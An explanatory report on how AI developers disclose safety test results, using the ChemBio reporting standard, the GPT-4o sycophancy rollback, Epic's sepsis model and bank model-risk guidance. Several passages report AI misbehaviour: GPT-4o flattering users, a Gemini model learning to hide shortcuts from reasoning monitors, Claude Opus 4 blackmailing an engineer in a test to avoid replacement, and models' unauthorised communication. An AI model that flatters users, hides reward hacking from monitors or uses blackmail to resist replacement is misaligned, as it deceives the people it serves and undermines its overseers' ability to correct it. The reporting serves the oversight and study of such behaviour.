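A published result can still mislead if the report does not explain the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model has knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be misused. Its 28 criteria include whether the report states the number of questions, the exact model version and how human experts did on the same test. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

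Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently judged most of the tests, and the researchers then invited the companies to object. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the scores show what the reports left out, not that the companies broke a promise. Some of the researchers had helped write the standard.

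One of their examples shows how a missing detail can make a bad result look milder. It involves a virology test where, as with hacking tests, a high score is the bad result. OpenAI used questions with one correct option each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct option. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an increase in a dangerous skill that the easier version did not show. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide the increase, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

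Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Readers of the original chart would have seen an ordinary improvement on the previous model. Adding the experts' scores gives them reason to ask whether the model can provide expert-level help.

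The researchers applied the standard to each test that a report presented. A developer could therefore earn full marks for ten well-described tests while leaving out an eleventh that went badly. One of the standard's criteria would make this harder by asking developers to state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. None of the three reports did so concretely.

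### Late reports

A report can also arrive too late for the people deciding whether to use the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published a safety document weeks after releasing that model. An AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome". The more detailed report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June, more than two months after the first document. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke Google's promises to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. Google had also labelled the first release experimental.

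The gap was shorter with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Google described its safety testing on 13 October.

### Absent or withheld?

Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not publish results of pre-release risk tests at launch. The index doesn't show how many of the nine had run tests and withheld the results, so the number could be anywhere from zero to nine. Under the simple assumptions of the earlier worked example, when 69% of developers are silent, 31% of the silent ones are hiding a result, which would be about three of these nine. Some of the nine may only have delayed publication, as Google did with its risk tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

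The social-impact audit also gives the same score, 0, to a developer that never tested for bias and to one that tested, found a serious problem and didn't report it. Reuel and colleagues recorded only whether developers reported a test, not how good the test was.

Their anonymous interviews with ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models give better evidence of the motives. One person said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person explained that evaluations often go ahead only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, which suggests that many unfavourable results are never produced. Ten interviews cannot show how common each motive is, but they do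 suggest that developers withhold some results and never run some evaluations.

### How OpenAI lost a warning about GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows in unusual detail how a warning can go unheeded inside a company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

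OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, sets out the checks that the update had passed:

1. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
2. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress over time.
3. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy.
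4. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.

The company launched an update that had good measurements even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it. The decision-makers therefore had only the experts' impression of a problem to weigh against numerical results. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B results over its human testers. In the bank supervisors' terms, the testers had the competence for effective challenge but lacked the influence.

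The favourable numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win users' approval will probably pass a test of whether users approve of it, even if it has other faults.

An audit of model reports would have missed all this. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. The problem came to light because so many people used the model. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, to let experts' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to list known limitations for smaller updates too. All of this comes from the company's own account, which outsiders cannot check, though it reflects poorly on the company.

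Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that nobody raised its significance with more senior staff.

### Bad news that developers chose to publish

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. One example from Google concerns shortcuts, which are ways for a model to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

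If Google had published only the first number, the penalty would have looked like a success. The second number suggests that the model had partly learnt not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning, which makes them harder for monitors to catch. But the disclosure also supports Google's own policy, because the company cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

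Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 Risk Report that its classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, during which about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

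The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the retained transcripts. Excluding deliberate attacks by testers, the search flagged 62 transcripts, in which the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the gap themselves.

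In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought moderately better of Anthropic because it had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that condition, because the public version of Anthropic's report withholds some weaknesses in the company's monitoring. It also withholds caveats on six of the ten controls that protect its models from theft, without identifying the six. METR disputes the report's account of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

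These cases show that developers voluntarily publish some bad results. They are much weaker evidence that developers will publish results that would still hurt them. Anthropic had closed the gap months before reporting it, and Google could present its accident as a lesson. A developer would find it harder to publish a serious failure that it could not fix in a model it was about to sell. Developers can also be open about one subject and not another. Anthropic's release reports, for example, scored 0 on environmental costs in the social-impact audit.

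### What frankness costs

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 is the best-known case of a developer's own report bringing it bad publicity. The report described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that a newer system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of the trials in which the new system was said to share its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it few options other than blackmail or accepting replacement.

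Many headlines that week were about an AI that blackmails engineers who try to replace it, and readers had to read further to learn that the engineer and the affair were invented. A month later, Anthropic ran similar tests on several developers' models, and in one version leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek also resorted to blackmail most of the time. The early headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had run such a test and published the result.

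In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as low but not negligible. The headlines included Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Both fairly describe passages in the report, but a competitor that had not run these tests, or had kept the results to itself, would have had no such headlines.

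The prospect of bad headlines keeps the worst results hidden, as the cost of publishing did in the earlier disclosure example. Wan and colleagues suggest that similar pressure explains why the five most prominent companies in their index all ranked in the middle, since such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

There is less evidence that frank reporting does lasting damage. Alarming coverage is easy to find, but it doesn't show that customers left, and Anthropic kept publishing such reports after the blackmail story. Some readers also reward candour, as thezvi did.

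When one company is frank, it can also become harder for its competitors to stay silent. On 10 August 2026, Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at its contractor Irregular, had seen unusual activity in certain test environments before 23 July. Anthropic's reply did not address the question. OpenAI's admission that its own staff had seen signs in May gave Casar a reason to ask again.

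## The Epic sepsis model: outsiders find what the vendor's tests missed

Customers can seldom check what an AI developer's report leaves out, because they lack the records that would show it. A hospital that uses software to predict an illness is better placed, because it later learns which patients became ill and can compare the predictions with what happened. Bank supervisors call this outcomes analysis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan made that comparison for Epic's sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction models in American medicine, and found that it did much worse than Epic had reported.

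Epic Systems, the Wisconsin company that developed the sepsis prediction model, supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in hospital have it. Early treatment improves patients' chances, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

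### What hospitals knew when they adopted it

Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model used 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders. Every 15 minutes the software gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Staff received an alert if the score reached a threshold the hospital had set.

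Epic did not charge for the model, and it paid some hospitals that adopted its algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Hospitals that used the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive up to $1 million. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or their own. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

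These customers' main evidence was Epic's own confidential information sheet. One of the Michigan researchers told ContagionLive, in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*, that it is hard to know how much to trust such a sheet without independent evaluation. A few hospitals ran their own checks. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, tested the model on its patients for six months before using it and found it about as accurate as Epic had. Michigan checked the model because the health system had asked Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, to chair a committee overseeing its machine learning. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that the hospital had a licence for the model, but nobody had independently validated it.

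### What Michigan found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the records met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours, showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

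The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's sheet. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5, so at 0.63 the model put 37% of such pairs in the wrong order. The AUC does not depend on which threshold the hospital picks.

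Staff on a ward see alerts, so for them the threshold matters a great deal. Michigan's was 6, which gives these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

For every 1,000 patients admitted, the software would flag 181, of whom 22 would develop sepsis. It would miss another 44 with sepsis. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, while flagging the same share of patients at random would catch 18%, so it did better than chance. But doctors had already given most of those 22 patients antibiotics in good time. Only about five of the 181 flagged patients had sepsis that doctors were slow to treat. If staff re-examined patients at every high score, they would make 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

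### Epic's objections

Jercich quotes Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

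Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, confirm that Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, and that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. Calling the threshold "hypothetical" is fair in only one respect: the 2021 study left out stays in which staff could have received live alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would still have missed all 1,709 patients whose scores never reached 6. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC.

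Epic's figure of 183 is correct and comes from the study itself. But about 680 of the 1,709 patients the model missed (40%) also received antibiotics late or not at all. The model would therefore have caught roughly a fifth of the patients who most needed it, with 38 alerts for each one it caught.

The definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition and wasn't wrong. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Other researchers later ran a study that also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

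Kamran and colleagues tested how much the timing of the scores matters, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic had claimed. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. This is probably because the model's inputs included medication orders. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the software then warns her about something she already suspects.

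Copying doctors explains only part of the last drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders as an input, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, because predicting sepsis earlier, from less data, is harder for any model. Epic's AUC fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so more than half of Epic's loss may have been unrelated to copying doctors.

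### Why a model does worse somewhere new

Epic had used data from three health systems, and Michigan was not one of them, so 0.63 is an out-of-distribution result. But the 0.87 also came from Michigan's patients, so unfamiliar patients were probably not the main reason for the gap, and much of it came from asking a more useful question than Epic had asked.

The model's performance does depend on the patients, though. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the revised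 model within a single health system, where its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Conditions can also change after a hospital has tested the model. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Alerts can become less reliable where sepsis is rarer, even if the model detects it just as well. At Michigan, where 7% of patients had sepsis, the model flagged 33% of them and 17% of the other patients, and about one alert in eight was correct. If the model flagged patients at the same rates in a hospital where 2.2% had sepsis, only one alert in 24 would be correct.

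### Later tests and a revised model

Other hospitals' results with the first version were mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments in Texas, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. But in a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff could see the model's warnings, and the hospital ended the trial early because it was going so well. Even a mediocre predictor may help if it gets staff to look at the right patients a little earlier. However, the trial tested the warnings together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who acted on them, so it can't show how much the model itself contributed.

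Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper can't have prompted the project. Epic gave the new version to customers in 2022. It uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version, running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remained a problem, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital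 that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why Epic's figures held up this time. It can't be the whole explanation, because Tuttle, Maas and colleagues still got 0.86 when they tested the version without local training at three Boston-area hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Agreeing on a definition of sepsis probably helped too.

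The 0.86 from the Boston data came from comparing each patient's highest score, taken from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores in the same data predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. A vendor could truthfully publish either figure. The drop is not always so steep, as Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours.

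The old model stayed in use despite the bad publicity. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using it, and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### How often anyone checks

Hospitals can now test such a model before relying on it. Mass General Brigham, the health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, trained the new version on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, then stored the model's scores for more than five months without showing them to clinicians. Alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the consensus definition treats those orders as evidence of infection, so a hospital that tests a model after switching on its alerts may overestimate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own study, although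 sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new model was introduced.

Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. By June 2026, published tests of the second version of Epic's model covered about six health systems, most of them with university hospitals. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care, so less widely used tools have probably had even less outside testing. Published studies undercount the tests, because a hospital that dislikes a model's results may leave it switched off and publish nothing. Other hospitals then can't learn from the test, much as doctors can't learn from an unpublished drug trial.

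### Why this result came out, and whether an AI developer's would

Epic could not suppress the Michigan result. The hospital's records contained both the scores and the patients' outcomes. The researchers worked for one of Epic's customers, which reverses the usual issuer-pays problem, and *JAMA Internal Medicine* published their work. Epic's payments to hospitals for adopting its algorithms might make some reluctant to criticise it, but did not let it control what researchers wrote.

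Businesses that use general-purpose AI models can also check them when the work has a clear outcome. A hospital can compare a language model's suggested diagnoses with the final ones, and a software company can count how many of a model's bug fixes failed. These customers don't depend on the developer for income, and journals will publish their findings. Much other work, such as giving advice or summarising documents, has no later event that shows whether the model was right.

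Delay is a bigger obstacle. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, and the paper appeared 20 months later, in June 2021. That was soon enough for a model with fixed weights that hospitals kept for years. A general-purpose model may be obsolete after 20 months, or its developer may have changed it during the study, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Customers are also poorly placed to find rare failures. Sepsis occurred 2,552 times in Michigan's sample, enough for a reliable estimate. A failure that happens once in 100,000 stays would have had a 68% chance of not appearing in that sample. To find rare but disastrous failures, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, outsiders would need to run deliberate tests, often with access that only the developer can give.

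## What bank model risk guidance asks for

Finding rare failures takes access, so bank supervisors have the checkers work inside the bank. These validators are usually employees who can see the data, the code and the developers' notes. They should not have built the model, and government examiners can read their reports. The fullest American description of the job is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 after its covering letter. It was issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises bank holding companies, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies replaced it with a looser version in April 2026, but the 2011 text explains the reasoning in more detail.

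### Model risk

Under SR 11-7, a model is a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. A method that relies on expert judgement also counts if its output is a number. A language model that scores loan applications would therefore qualify, but a chatbot that answers customers' questions probably would not.

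Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The model may contain errors, such as bad data or faulty code, or the bank may apply a sound model to something it does not suit. The regulators were particularly worried about banks using models outside the environment they were designed for, which is the out-of-distribution problem. This can happen deliberately, when a bank applies an old model to a new product, or without the bank noticing, as markets and customers change.

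SR 11-7 tells developers to test models under a range of market conditions, including some well outside normal expectations. It also tells them to try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working, and to document the results.

### Validation step by step

Before a bank uses a model, a validator first assesses whether it is conceptually sound. She reads the developers' documentation, asks why they chose this method and these variables, compares the alternatives, and checks whether the data represent the bank's own customers. Then she varies the inputs, one at a time and several together. If a small change in a borrower's income doubles the predicted risk, the model may be unstable. Regulators want managers to have a clear plan for using these results, which leaves less room to explain away a bad one.

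This step could have helped OpenAI with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A validator reviewing the design would probably have asked why the company was judging the model by the same kind of user ratings used to train it.

Once the model is in use, the validator moves to ongoing monitoring. She checks that the data are still complete, that nobody has changed the code without approval and that staff are not using the model beyond its purpose. She also looks at overrides, the cases where staff overrule the model. If they often do, or if their decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs rebuilding. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, or comparing the model with other data or models.

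The last part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened, as the Michigan researchers did for Epic's sepsis model. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. The comparison covers the same length of time as the forecast, so testing a model that predicts default within 12 months requires 12 months of outcomes. For value at risk, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed only on rare days, the validator counts the days when losses exceeded the estimate and checks whether they came in clusters.

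The regulators do not accept testing on a holdout sample, data that developers set aside while building the model, as a substitute for back-testing. The sample usually comes from the same period and kind of customer as the rest of the data. Many AI benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because developers run the tests before release on tasks whose general form they already know.

Back-testing a model that forecasts far ahead can take years, so SR 11-7 recommends early-warning measures in the meantime. The guidance also says that a bank revising a model should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, as researchers later did with Epic's two versions. If the new version does no better, it needs more work.

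Banks should review every model at least once a year and validate any material change. If the validator finds significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until they are fixed. If there is too little data to run a test, the bank should record that, tell users and senior managers, and add other safeguards. A reader of a bank's validation report should therefore be able to tell whether a condition was tested with a good result or not tested at all, which readers of AI developers' model reports often can't do.

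### Effective challenge

Validation is one form of effective challenge, which depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence.

Validators should generally have no role in building or using the model and no stake in its approval, so that they have the right incentives. Separate reporting lines can help, but the regulators judge independence by "actions and outcomes". They let developers do some of the validation, provided an independent person reviews that work and carries out further checks. They also suggest tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they are.

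Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as statistics. A validator who understands regression but has never seen how a bank collects an overdue loan may miss an important assumption. She will need the developer's help, but she should not treat the developer as an objective source.

Influence means that validators have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings higher up. Whoever they report to needs enough standing to get problems fixed, and the bank's risk-control staff should have the power to restrict a model's use. The regulators suggest looking for cases in which validation led to a change. An AI company could similarly ask which releases its testers delayed, restricted or stopped in the past year. If there were none, either no release needed it or the testers have little influence.

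Internal auditors then check the validators, including whether they have "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". Senior managers report significant model risk to the board.

The regulators did not think banks could leave this job to the people who use the models. Users know a lot, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trader whose model understates risk can take bigger positions and has no reason to complain. The same bias can inflate AI test scores without any dishonesty. If developers look for bugs whenever a score is surprisingly low but accept surprisingly high scores straight away, they will correct only the errors that lower their scores.

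### Challenger models

SR 11-7 describes benchmarking, although people often credit it with requiring challenger models. A bank might compare its credit model with one from a vendor or an industry consortium, or with data from a credit bureau. For securities, it might compare its pricing model with a more accurate one that is too slow to run every day. If the results differ, the bank should find out why, but the difference does not prove the main model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. Close agreement can be misleading too, for example if both models were built on data from the same good years.

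The expectation that banks use "benchmark or challenger models" comes from the Federal Reserve's (2015) guidance on capital planning, SR 15-18. Capital planning includes estimating whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. Severe recessions are rare, so banks have few outcomes to test a model against, which makes comparing it with a second model more useful. The guidance originally covered the largest and most complex banks, but since January 2021 it has applied only to the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

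Those banks should use challengers for all their material portfolios. The Federal Reserve considers them particularly important when the main model has shown significant deficiencies or is still in development. If the challenger exposes a flaw, the bank should consider changing the main model, developing a different method or applying an overlay (a manual adjustment to the model's output). A challenger needs validation itself only if it feeds into the bank's final estimates, but staff who use one just as a check should still make sure it is rigorous.

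Overlays could easily become a way to hide a bad model, so the Federal Reserve set rules for them too. Senior managers should see the results with and without the adjustment. The people who set an overlay should not also challenge it. A general cushion for unspecified weaknesses is not normally good practice. A bank that relies heavily on overlays should consider rebuilding the models.

### What happens when the challenger disagrees

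Suppose a bank wants to make 10,000 loans of $20,000 each. Its main model was built on data from salaried borrowers, but 2,000 of the new customers, such as delivery drivers, have irregular incomes. The validator runs a challenger model that uses a different method and credit-bureau data from many lenders.

| Borrowers | Number | Main model: defaults in a year | Challenger: defaults in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
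| Salaried | 8,000 | 160 (2.0%) | 152 (1.9%) |
| Irregular income | 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 120 (6.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 220 (2.2%) | 272 (2.7%) |

The totals are close, but the challenger predicts twice as many defaults in the new group. The bank loses 60% of the loan, or $12,000, on each default. Before those losses, it expects to earn 3% of the $40 million it lends to this group, or $1.2 million. The main model predicts default losses of $720,000, which would leave a profit of $480,000. The challenger predicts default losses of $1.44 million, which would leave the bank with a loss of $240,000.

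The validator first checks whether the two models predict the same thing. The challenger counts a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment, while the main model counts it after 90. Some borrowers with irregular incomes miss the 60-day mark but catch up before day 90, so under the 90-day definition the challenger's predicted default rate for this group drops to 5%, or 100 defaults. The rate for salaried borrowers barely changes. Lending to the irregular-income group would then break even. The different definitions explain part of the disagreement, as they did with sepsis, but a substantial gap remains.

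She then looks at the 30,000 past loans that the developers used for the main model. Only 300 went to people with irregular incomes, and nine of those borrowers defaulted, which is where the 3% comes from. With so few cases, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so she can't rule out the challenger's 5% using the main model's own data.

She has to act before anyone can find out which model is right. She could bar the bank from using the main model for this group, or approve a trial of 500 loans with an overlay that sets the predicted default rate at 5%. The trial will break even if the challenger model is right and earn $120,000 if the main model is right.

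Before the trial begins, she also sets a limit on defaults. The main model predicts 15 defaults among the 500 borrowers, and the challenger predicts 25. If she rejects the main model at 23 or more, she has about a 3% chance of rejecting it when the true default rate is 3%, as it predicts, and about a 70% chance when the true rate is 5%. A trial with fewer than 23 defaults would therefore be weak evidence that the model is sound. If the bank made all 2,000 loans, a limit of 76 would detect a true rate of 5% about 99% of the time, but by then the bank would have lent $40 million using a faulty model. These figures assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession, many default together, so the test would be less reliable.

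The head of lending may want to make all 2,000 loans at once, because the main model predicts they will earn $480,000. The validator's analysis will not stop him unless she has the authority to enforce the trial. Under SR 11-7, the bank would list the restriction in its model inventory and describe the deficiency in the validation report. Auditors and examiners could read both, so even if the head of lending won the argument, he could not easily hide the bad result.

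### The 2026 replacement

CBA (2025), the trade association for consumer banks, called the old guidance an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI, but argued that clarifying it would reduce barriers to adoption.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge, and challengers still need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change. Much of the detail is different:

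| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of validation | Generally by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in approval | Quality depends on rigour and effectiveness rather than organisational structure |
| Incentives | Separation from development, with pay that rewards critical review | Attention to conflicts of interest, with no mention of pay |
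| Frequency | Review of every model at least once a year | Varies with the model and with practical constraints |
| Use before validation | When testing is not feasible, with disclosure and other controls | Also when there is an urgent business need, with disclosure and controls |
| Serious deficiencies | No use, or only tightly restricted use, until the bank resolves them | The bank considers whether to correct the model |

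The change on independence is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 also gave results more weight than reporting lines. Copying the exception for urgent business needs would be risky for AI, because nearly every AI launch can seem urgent.

The agencies also state that failing to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". This partly restates existing rules on the status of guidance, which a footnote cites, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. But a validator who is losing an argument can no longer warn her managers that examiners will criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners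 to criticise banks.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose their own controls for them. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

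The agencies said in the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they planned to request public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued that request by early December 2026, so it has not yet led to any new rules.

Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. The framework covers testing, monitoring and independent challenge, and it mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. But it sets no enforceable standards, and banks may adjust how independent their checks are to suit each use, according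 to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

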